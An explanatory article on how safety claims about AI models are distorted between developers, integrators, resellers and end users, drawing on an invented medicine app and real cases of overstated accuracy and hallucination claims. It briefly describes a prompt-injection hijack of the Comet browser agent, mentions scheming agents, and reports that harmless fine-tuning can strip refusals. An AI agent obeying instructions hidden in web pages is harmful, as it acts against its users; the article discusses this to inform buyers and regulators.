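# How AI safety claims change between the model developer and the end user

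## Who stands between the developer of an AI model and the person who uses it?

An AI safety claim is any statement, name or label that tells people how safe or reliable an AI system is, or who it is suitable for. The first claims about a model usually come from the company that trained it, which tests the model and publishes a report on the results. Few users read that report. They use the model through another product, such as a help window on a bank's website, a note-taking tool at work, a talking toy or an app with its own brand. Several organisations may stand between the trained model and the user. Together they form the deployment chain, and each makes its own claims about what the product can do and who can safely use it. Carmakers had a similar problem earlier with names such as "Autopilot" for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to watch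 the road at all times.

It is hard to say how much AI reaches people through such a chain. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms already used AI, and a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. Those figures are two years old and cover one closely regulated industry. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh expected bought-in services to become the main way organisations get AI, because few can afford the data, staff and computing power to build their own.

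### One chain, link by link

In an invented example, the model developer is Larkfield, a company that trains a language model called Larkfield 2 and publishes the first claims and test results about it.

Most customers can't run a model of that size on their own computers, so a cloud company runs it in its data centres and sells access. The customer's software sends text to this host through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and the host charges for each call. According to Cobbe and colleagues, hosts usually offer a standard-form contract, at least to smaller customers, and make few if any checks on who the customer is or what they intend to do.

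A small software firm buys access to Larkfield 2 and builds Nurse Nell, an app that reminds people to take their medicines and answers questions about them. This firm is the integrator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) lists what goes into even a simple product such as a meeting summariser: the underlying model, any further training that specialises it, the documents it looks up while running, the standing instructions in its prompt, and the surrounding software. Larkfield tested the model, but Nurse Nell's maker chose the other parts. Real integrators work the same way. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-supervision software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackages OpenAI's GPT-3.

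A pharmacy chain then sells Nurse Nell in its shops, and an app store lists it. Both are resellers, which are companies that sell access to a model, or a product containing one, that they did not build. The cloud host is also a reseller, but its customers are programmers rather than shoppers.

A care home buys the app for the tablets in its residents' rooms. That makes the home a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI product into use with its own staff, customers or public. The resident who asks Nell about a missed pill is the end user. If a carer asks for her, the answer still affects her, though she may never use the app herself. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call such a person the recipient in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

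Real chains are messier than this, partly because one company can hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, supplies models to other firms and operates its own chatbot. Someone who uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's website is dealing almost directly with the developer. But according to the same records, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Microsoft also builds those models into its own products. The routes also change over time. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues described OpenAI's commercial services as available only through Azure, but Cen and colleagues now list them on Google Cloud as well.

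The law and the research also use some terms differently. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark. Larkfield is a provider, and so is the maker of Nurse Nell, which is also a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system. The pharmacy chain is a "distributor" as long as it sells the app as someone else's. If it had commissioned the app and sold it under its own brand, it would be a provider. The care home is a "deployer", but a pensioner who uses Nell privately at home is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Reed and colleagues call the Act's terms unhelpful and use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model. A sentence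 about what "deployers" know can therefore refer to the care home or the app-maker, depending on who wrote it.

### The five pieces of a safety claim

Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield publishes this: "Larkfield 2 (March release), running with our safety filter, declined to name a medicine dose in 490 of 500 test conversations with adults in English. Customers may not offer it to children or use it in place of a pharmacist." The statement contains five pieces of information: the model version, the safety filter, the test result, the test conditions, and the limits on use.

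- The system: the March release of Larkfield 2, with Larkfield's filter in front of it.
- The property claimed: it declines to name a medicine dose.
- The conditions of use: adults, writing in English, with the filter on. Conditions of use are the users, inputs, settings and supervision under which someone tested the claim and under which it holds.
- The evidence: 500 conversations and 490 refusals.
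- The restrictions: no children, and no replacing the pharmacist.

A condition describes how the app was tested, while a restriction limits how the customer may use it. Larkfield has neither tested the app in Polish nor forbidden its use in that language, so a care home with Polish-speaking residents breaks no rule by using it but has no evidence of how it behaves in Polish. Knowing the refusal rate also lets a reader estimate how often the app will fail. If residents ask for a dose a hundred times a week, and ask in the way the testers did, an app that refuses 98% of the time will state a dose about twice a week, though it isn't supposed to state any.

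The "system" in a developer's safety argument can include staff and monitoring that customers never receive. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) separate claims, argument and evidence from the description of the system in its surroundings. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work next to people. They started from a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published about AI agents that scheme, meaning agents that covertly pursue aims of their own. The robotics company could not simply reuse that argument, because part of it relied on the developer's oversight, which customers don't get with the agent.

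### The documents that carry claims

Each company in the chain has its own documents, which reach different people. Reader counts are scarce, so the third column of this table is a rough guess at each document's readership, based on where companies publish it.

| Document | Who writes it | Who is likely to read it | Pieces it usually contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card: a published report on the tests, limits and safeguards of a model or product | Developer | Researchers, journalists, some integrators' engineers | All five, at length |
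| Usage policy | Developer or host | Integrators' lawyers and compliance staff | Restrictions |
| Contract | Whoever is selling at that link | The two parties to it, if they read it | Restrictions and disclaimers |
| Product page | Integrator | Buyers comparing products | The property, sometimes a figure |
| App-store or shop listing | Integrator or reseller, in the marketplace's format | Shoppers, parents, carers | The property, an age rating |
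| Product name | Integrator's or reseller's marketing staff | Everyone | The property, by suggestion |

The system card grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to make a model's intended uses clear and to discourage unsuitable ones. Sheh and Geappen compare it to a nutrition label. The comparison is apt, except that a food company has to print its label on the packet, while Larkfield publishes its card on its website and Nurse Nell is sold in the pharmacy.

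The name "Nurse Nell" also makes a claim, since a frightened resident may well take it to mean that the app has a nurse's training, though nobody at the software firm wrote that. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the industry into six roles, from chip and data suppliers to consumers, and concludes that the firms facing the user heavily influence how people understand and use a model. Sheh and Geappen put end users among those most exposed to marketing and least informed. Sometimes users have no document at all. In one of Sheh and Geappen's examples, an update to a medical-records tablet adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard, and a clinician used to the old one may not notice that the software has begun to augment what they enter.

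Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" depends on its instructions for use, its technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If the product page for Nurse Nell advertises round-the-clock medicine advice, then giving that advice is part of the app's intended purpose, even if its contract says otherwise. The resulting legal duties differ by role.

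### Why nobody sees the whole chain

The care home can ask the pharmacy chain about the model, and the pharmacy chain can ask the app-maker, but the questions tend to stop there. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon, the point in a chain beyond which a given company cannot see. A company generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but beyond one or two steps in either direction it may know nothing. Larkfield cannot see that its model is answering questions in a care home. The care home has no access to the model and often no information about how it was trained or tested.

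A system prompt is a block of text that enters the model before anything the user types and takes precedence over it. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that the developer writes one and the integrator adds another. Each sees only its own, and the user sees neither. One prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggested to its customers told the model to decline to reveal its rules because they were confidential and permanent. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 demographic groups, placing the same fact about a person in either the system prompt or the user's message. In all six models, descriptions of demographic groups were more biased when the fact was in the system prompt. An integrator who puts such facts there changes the product's behaviour in a way that neither the developer nor the user can observe.

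Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm may never learn of a risk it has to manage. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may arise only when two companies' components are combined, so nobody could have reported it beforehand. The third seems the hardest to fix, since full disclosure by every company would still miss it. Cobbe and colleagues describe a similar problem with risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a company built the model and where people use it. Often no single company knows both. Even a customer who once understood a model may fall behind, because developers keep updating it.

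In the British survey, 46% of responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, according to *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK. The problem seemed worst among firms relying on third-party systems. The respondents were banks and insurers with compliance departments, so a care home is unlikely to understand its AI any better.

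A company's size affects how much it can find out about its suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can have notable influence over model and infrastructure suppliers, whereas a small firm must accept the standard contract or go without. But even large customers can't get everything. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, as a component they could build on, but that the leading developers do not make one available.

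Cen and colleagues' November 2026 mapping is the best picture so far of the organisations further downstream. They started from 36 large model providers, searched the public web month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company pages. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. When they checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right on every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status.

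Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of the relationships. For AI models alone, the share is about 85%. Cen and colleagues also report that concentration is rising even as more companies join, though the evidence for this is weaker. Two of their measures support it, but a third, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, also drifts upward over the period, which by their own definition means a more even spread. The measures count relationships, not money, and starting from 36 big providers skews the results towards them.

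For safety claims, the exact trend matters less than the fact that a small number of developers write the first claims for a very large number of products. A loosely worded claim can therefore reappear in many products, most of which the developer has no practical way of knowing about. The map doesn't remove this limit, because it is built from public documents. It can show that one firm supplies another, but not which filter was running or what the contract said about children. It would probably not include a firm as small as the maker of Nurse Nell.

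### Two kinds of misuse

People can misuse Nurse Nell in two ways. The first is over-reliance, which means trusting a system further than its evidence supports. A carer in a hurry, for example, may act on the app's answer without checking the leaflet. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk of over-reliance wherever an AI only advises and a human formally decides, since the human may at some point stop judging and approve whatever the AI suggests. Buying a product for someone it doesn't suit, such as a child, is also over-reliance, because the buyer is trusting it beyond its limits. The second is deliberate harm. A visitor might pick up a resident's tablet and ask how much of her heart medicine would be fatal.

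The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". This easily covers the hurried carer, and could cover the visitor if a supplier ought to have expected someone like that.

A false claim leads to harm in a different way in each case. The carer causes harm because she believes it. If the shop listing had not promised reliable medicine advice, she might have opened the leaflet. The visitor doesn't need to believe the claim, and would be glad to find it untrue. In that case the claim misleads other people, such as a manager who has read that the app won't name a dose and so sees no reason to lock the tablets away at visiting time.

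## How does a safety claim change on its way to the user?

On the shop listing for Nurse Nell, Larkfield's result of 490 refusals in 500 test conversations became "Never names a dose". The listing omits the version, the filter, the ten failures, the test conditions and the restrictions. Nobody had to lie for this to happen, because the person writing the listing had room for only four words. The manager who leaves the care home's tablets unlocked has read one part of Larkfield's five-part claim.

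In practice, most steps between the developer and the user are private, so an outsider usually sees the first claim or the last one but not both. The exceptions come mainly from regulators, who can force companies to make documents public, and from researchers who got access to a product and tested it themselves.

### A result moves to other conditions

The clearest example starts with a student project in Norway and ends on a marketing website in Arizona. Both appear in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a 2025 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

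Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool called the AI Content Detector. It coloured each passage of a customer's text red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be machine-written. By October 2023 the company claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said there that it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

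According to the FTC, Workado did not train the model itself. Students in Norway built it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. They named it RoBERTa-academic-detector, which indicated that it was meant for academic text, but Workado dropped that name.

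Workado got its 98.3% from the students' results on academic text, where the model did very well. The students also published results for text unlike their training data. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado sold the tool for use on marketing copy but ran no tests of its own on that kind of text.

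Suppose an agency runs 500 AI-written articles through the detector. A reader of the advertisement would expect it to catch about 491. At the rate the students measured, it would catch 266 and label the other 234 as human-written.

The FTC gives no figure for how the detector treats human writing, but one can estimate it by assuming that the two non-academic results come from the same test and that humans wrote half the texts. The 74.5% is then the average of 53.2% on the AI texts and 95.8% on the human ones. In a test of 1,000 articles, half of them human-written, the detector would wrongly flag about 21 of the human ones. A red result would be much more reliable than a green one, since 266 of the 287 flagged articles would be AI-written, but so would about a third of the articles that passed. Most of Workado's customers were marketers checking whether their copy would pass as human, so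 they wanted the green result.

The agency calls the detector barely better than a coin toss. The comparison is fair for AI-written marketing text, but a coin toss would also flag half of the human-written articles, and the detector probably flags far fewer.

The figure changed again when the FTC announced the proposed settlement. The agency told the press that "independent testing" had shown an accuracy of just 53% on general-purpose content. But 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, and the best overall accuracy was 74.5%. The testers were independent of Workado, but they were also the students who had built the model. The FTC thus misused an accuracy figure, the same kind of error its case was about, though it had no motive to mislead anyone.

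Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, a general standard in American advertising law. Other sellers have applied claims to a different kind of user rather than a different kind of text, for instance by putting chatbots made for adults into toys.

### The limits fall away

Workado's number was real but applied to a different kind of text. Sellers of legal research tools made claims that were true only under an unusually narrow definition, which rarely appeared alongside the claim.

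Language models sometimes state false things fluently, a problem called hallucination. In 2023, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Earlier research had found that general models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. Companies then built legal research tools on such models and told lawyers that they had dealt with the problem. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, claimed that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that the method behind its Westlaw tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

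The method is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the language model along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. This helps, but the search may return the wrong case or one that a later court overruled, and the model may misread the right case.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic test of these products. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 depended on a particular place or date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, like a request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from a solar panel. The researchers registered the questions publicly before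 running them, so they could not later keep only those that made the tools look bad. They pasted each question into three commercial products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained something false or cited a source that did not support the point. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, as did refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
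|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | more than one in six |

A fourth reviewer, who saw only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. Some individual grades are therefore open to dispute, but not enough of them to make a claim of "nearly zero" accurate.

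For comparison, the researchers also put the questions to GPT-4, the general model on which Westlaw's tool appeared to run. Without a legal database, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of them, according to the chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal tools did better, though the comparison may overstate their advantage, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Some of the improvement also came from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI giving direct answers to fewer questions than GPT-4 did. The answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

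LexisNexis's promise holds only on a very literal reading, in which a citation is hallucination-free if it links to a real case. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a working link. A different judge had written the opinion, and it had hardly ever been cited. They point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be hallucination-free in this sense. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer who checks only that the case exists would miss them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cited cases that did not stand for the principle in question, which the defender learned only by reading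 the cases.

The vendors objected to the Stanford results. Thomson Reuters said that its internal testing showed a lower rate, but the companies responded with data they have not made public, according to a commentator quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the researchers released their first results. The vendors' best point is that the products have changed. Anyone who quotes 17% or 33% as the error rate in late 2026 is applying a result to conditions in which it was not measured, as Workado did.

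More recent evidence is mixed, and some of it concerns different products. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four beat a group of practising lawyers on the overall score, which also counted the quality of the sources. On source quality, the legal products led ChatGPT by an average of six points, so their databases seem to have improved their citations but not the accuracy of their answers.

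The market leaders are missing from those results, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals let every vendor withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Letting vendors withdraw probably makes the industry look better than it is.

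*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gave the market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis, a harder test. Both companies advertise AI surveys that compare a point of law across all fifty states, a job that can take lawyers weeks. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a compilation by government attorneys. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. An ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study had done better than either, and answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%.

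Westlaw's product answered yes far too often, producing 596 false positives, while LexisNexis's found only 29% of the laws it should have found. Westlaw's 300-character input limit may have contributed to its errors, since the researchers had to cut most of the context from their questions, but customers face the same limit.

In April 2026 an American federal appeals court ruled on a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. LLRX reports that every authority in the brief was real, but that it contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and that the court held the lawyer responsible for not checking it. One brief can't establish an error rate, but this one fits the pattern from 2024, and the product has the same name as the one Casetext had said did not make up facts.

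*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, which had reached 2,203 entries, more than half of them from 2026. Such counts are weak evidence about the specialist tools, since Afane and colleagues found, when the total was just over four hundred, that most cases came from consumer chatbots. A company that builds on a general model also cannot count on the next version to solve the problem, since *Commit or Abstain?* reports research in which eight generations of ChatGPT models showed no consistent fall in invented citations.

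*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a better standard: whether the source supports the point in that court, on that date and at that stage of the case. A vendor could test for that and publish the result, though it would be much longer and less attractive than "hallucination-free".

### A rate hardens

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, makes software that reads hospital records and drafts summaries of a patient's condition for staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These two figures are the same number written in different ways.

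In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. The office's press release said that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were using the product. The office gave no figure of its own and did not explain in the press release how it had tested the claim. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that it had stated its rate accurately. It therefore remains unclear whether Pieces overstated anything, but one can still examine whether a hospital could have known what the rate meant.

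First, it is unclear whether the rate is per summary or per statement. Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, fewer than 54 contained a severe hallucination. If it is per statement, and a summary has twenty statements, more than a thousand could have contained one.

The choice of denominator can matter even more than that. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research-built systems on questions about European data-protection law and a national civil code, and counted errors per statement and per answer. In the best system's answers about data protection, 1.5% of statements were unsupported or contradicted by the reference material. Because each answer had about 18 statements, 20% of the answers contained at least one such error. An advertiser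 could truthfully print either figure. Across all eight systems, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted statement.

Someone also has to decide which errors count as "severe" or "critical." Pieces said it had been developing its own system for classifying hallucinations by risk because the industry had none. This work is useful, but it means the company wrote the scale, applied it, and advertised the result.

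A rate this low is also very hard to establish. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 checked summaries without a severe error. At five minutes each, checking them would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years. Pieces may have had a faster method, perhaps using software for the first pass, but then the claim depends on how many errors the software misses, which a buyer also needed to know.

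The claim changed again when it reached the attorney general. The press release describes Pieces as claiming "an error rate or 'severe hallucination rate'" of less than 1 per 100,000. An error rate would include every wrong detail in every summary, a far bolder claim than Pieces had advertised. Here the regulator dropped the qualifier, and Pieces complained that the release misrepresented the agreement.

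The agreement lasts five years, carries no financial penalty and addresses the unclear points above. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces must define any such metric and explain the calculation, or hire an independent auditor. It must also help hospital staff understand how far to rely on the summaries. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that the state had alleged false, misleading or deceptive representations and that Pieces admitted no violation.

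### The model's record stands in for the product's

Nurse Nell's maker could publish no figures and write only "Powered by Larkfield 2". Readers who know that Larkfield tests its models carefully will assume that Nurse Nell is safe too. This change is the hardest to catch because the only statement on the page is true.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how often products leave that gap. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a company's customer database, rather than only answering questions. The index covers 30 prominent agents that anyone could use without programming, with 45 fields of information about each drawn from public sources. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and four sent substantive comments.

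Only four of the 30 agents had a system card covering the agent itself rather than just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage of the paper gives the number as two, but the main findings and the discussion both give four.) The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

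All four system cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their own models. None comes from a company that builds agents on another company's model, although readers need system cards most for those products. OpenAI controls the model, the surrounding software and the service for ChatGPT Agent, whereas an integrator controls less of its product and has apparently published less about it.

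A model's safety record doesn't automatically apply to an agent built on it, because much of the agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its memory, and the rules about when it must ask permission. One of the paper's case studies is Comet, a Perplexity browser that carries out web tasks by itself. In 2025 security researchers showed that instructions hidden in a malicious web page could hijack Comet, which treated the page's text as commands. Testing whether the underlying model refuses dangerous questions would not have revealed this flaw. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet.

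The other case is HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses assemble their own agents for sales and customer service, using only OpenAI's models. HubSpot publishes security and privacy certifications and says an outside firm tried to break into the system, but does not give the method or results. The business that configures an agent bears much of the responsibility for how it behaves. Such a business might see OpenAI's safety reports and HubSpot's certifications and conclude that somebody has tested the agent it just built. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

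These figures cover only what companies published about safety. A company may run careful tests and keep them private, and the researchers marked such fields "none found" rather than "none". They found nothing in 135 of the 240 safety fields, but one of the eight fields for each agent records known incidents, and a blank there may be good news. The index shows that most of these companies gave readers little to go on besides the model's record, but it doesn't show that any of them claimed that record as their own. The entries describe the market on 31 December 2025, so agents that appeared this year are missing.

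Some of the index's figures differ between the paper and a summary of it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from February 2026, gives 198 blank fields out of 1,350 and five agents with known security incidents, while the paper gives 227 and eight. The most likely explanation is that the researchers revised their entries after the summary came out. The figures of four, 25 and 23 are the same in both. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, on the project's own website, adds that 13 of the agents reached the highest levels of autonomy, and that only four of those 13 published any safety evaluations.

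### One company makes two promises

A company can also make a strong claim in its marketing and a weaker one in its legal terms at the same time. Nurse Nell's listing might offer "answers you can trust about your medicines", while a clause deep in the terms of service states that the answers are for information only and that nobody should rely on them. The firm's lawyer will quote that clause in a dispute with a resident who saw the listing.

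Two public statements by LexisNexis provide a milder example. In 2024 it said its hallucination-free linked citations rested on authoritative sources that users could rely on "with confidence". Later that year, when it released a second version of the tool, it wrote, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues quote both. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since both limit the guarantee to the links. But the first encourages lawyers to trust the answers, while in the second, made after customers had already bought the first version, LexisNexis concedes that the answers may be wrong.

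Two Thomson Reuters executives similarly seemed to differ on what "hallucination" means. One seemed in an interview to use the word only for a made-up case, statute or regulation. Another defined it in a December 2023 press release as any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. A tool that misdescribes a real judgment may well have hallucinated under the second definition, but not under the first. A buyer who had read the press release would therefore take "we avoid hallucinations" to cover much more than the first executive apparently meant.

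Lawyers must verify every citation whatever the tool's maker has told them, as the appeals court ruled in the CoCounsel case, so they may use the time that the first promise was meant to save to check whether the second holds. Checking is at least a known professional duty for lawyers, but the care-home resident has no comparable training and no database in which to check the answer.

### When the stronger claim is true

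A claim can also justifiably get stronger as it moves down the chain, because some of what an integrator adds works. In 2024, LexisNexis could have said that its tool hallucinated less than half as often as GPT-4 on the same legal questions. This would have been a stronger claim than anyone could make for the model alone, and the Stanford figures of 17% and 43% would have supported it, subject to the caveat about GPT-4's instructions.

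Afane and colleagues describe another case, a research system called STARA that some of the same team had built. STARA also relies on a language model, but it first splits a legal code into provisions and keeps track of their hierarchy, then attaches the definitions and cross-references that each provision depends on. On the fifty-state questions it scored 83%, against 58% and 64% for the two commercial tools.

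The researchers then found that many of STARA's apparent mistakes were real laws that the government attorneys had missed. Correcting these raised its score to 92%. The comparison before this correction is the fair one, because the team corrected the answer key only where it affected STARA, and some of the commercial tools' "errors" may also have been correct. The team was also partly marking its own system, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, STARA's builders did the main things to look for: they named what they had added, tested the finished system rather than the model inside it, and used questions that other people's systems had also been tested on.

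In the Nurse Nell example, Larkfield's model named a dose in 10 of 500 test conversations, or 2%. Suppose the app's maker adds a check that blocks any reply containing a number followed by a unit such as "mg", then repeats the 500 conversations with the complete app and finds that it names no dose. By the 3/*n* rule, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.6%. It can then honestly claim that the app "names a dose in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations", which is a stronger claim than Larkfield's. It still can't claim that the app "never names a dose", because at a hundred such conversations a week, a rate of 0.6% would mean a slip every couple of weeks. If the maker had added the check without repeating the test, the design would be plausible but wouldn't be enough to support a new claim.

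The repeated test also has to involve the people who will use the app. Das and colleagues found that their systems generally made fewer errors on questions framed as a legal expert would ask them than on questions framed as a citizen or civil servant would. An app that passes when pharmacists type the questions may do worse with residents. They might write "the little white one" instead of the drug's name, or "two" instead of "2 mg", which the new check would miss.

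A buyer should also ask how often the safeguard keeps the product from giving a useful answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same share of hallucinated answers, but Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of questions without a complete answer. An app that declines every question about medicines will never give a wrong dose, but it will be no use to anyone, so the maker should publish how often it helps as well as how often it fails.

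Finally, the claim needs a date and a version. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they were testing it. LexisNexis released the second version soon after they finished and before the journal article came out, so by the time most lawyers could read the results, the tested version was no longer on sale.

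## Is the system the user gets the one that was tested?

LexisNexis announced its second version, but many changes to AI products are unannounced, and almost any company in the deployment chain can make them. Suppose Larkfield tested its model in March and a care-home resident talks to Nurse Nell in October. By then the app's maker may have trained the model further, the cloud host may have compressed it, and Larkfield may have put a newer model behind the same name. The result of 490 refusals in 500 conversations is still accurate for the March test, but it applies to the October app only if none of those changes affected its refusals.

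### What can change after the test

Integrators often fine-tune a model for one job, which means training it a little further on examples of that job. Even harmless examples can undo much of a model's safety training. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), several experiments have shown that as few as 100 such examples can degrade safety severely. Screening the training data for toxic content doesn't help, because there is none.

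*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small Llama model, made by Meta, on medical question-answering with a standard method also substantially weakened its refusals of harmful requests. A modified method that protected the refusals during training kept them largely intact and reduced medical accuracy only slightly.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training with little effect on its other abilities, so an integrator who checks only whether its app still gives good answers may miss the damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested models that take speech as input. After training on harmless question-and-answer data, one of them, Kimi-Audio, complied with harmful requests 53 percentage points more often, while its score on a reasoning test fell by only about 5 points.

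Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on its size. Overall, medical training brought no significant safety benefit, so a care home can't assume that an app "built on a medical AI model" will refuse a dangerous request.

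Many integrators download a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned and shared on a site such as Hugging Face. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), they must decide whether to use, block or patch the model without a full account of how its supplier trained it. Some of the models the researchers reviewed came without safety notes, and the makers of others had deliberately removed the refusals.

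Larkfield can't settle the matter in advance with more thorough testing. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proves that tests based only on a model's answers cannot guarantee that the model will stay safe and honest after an update. This is roughly because two models can give the same answers today and still respond differently to the same further training.

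The host is more likely to compress a model than to retrain it. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the model needs, so a model with 405 billion weights shrinks from about 810 gigabytes to 405 and becomes much cheaper to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer could detect this compression from the text alone. They trained classifiers on thousands of answers from four models and from 8-bit versions of the same models. The classifiers picked the right version 48% to 52% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Similar classifiers in earlier research had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time.

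A compressed model whose everyday answers look the same is probably much the same in everyday use. But the prompts were ordinary conversation, and Cai and colleagues warn that compression may also affect safety or introduce bias, effects they did not measure.

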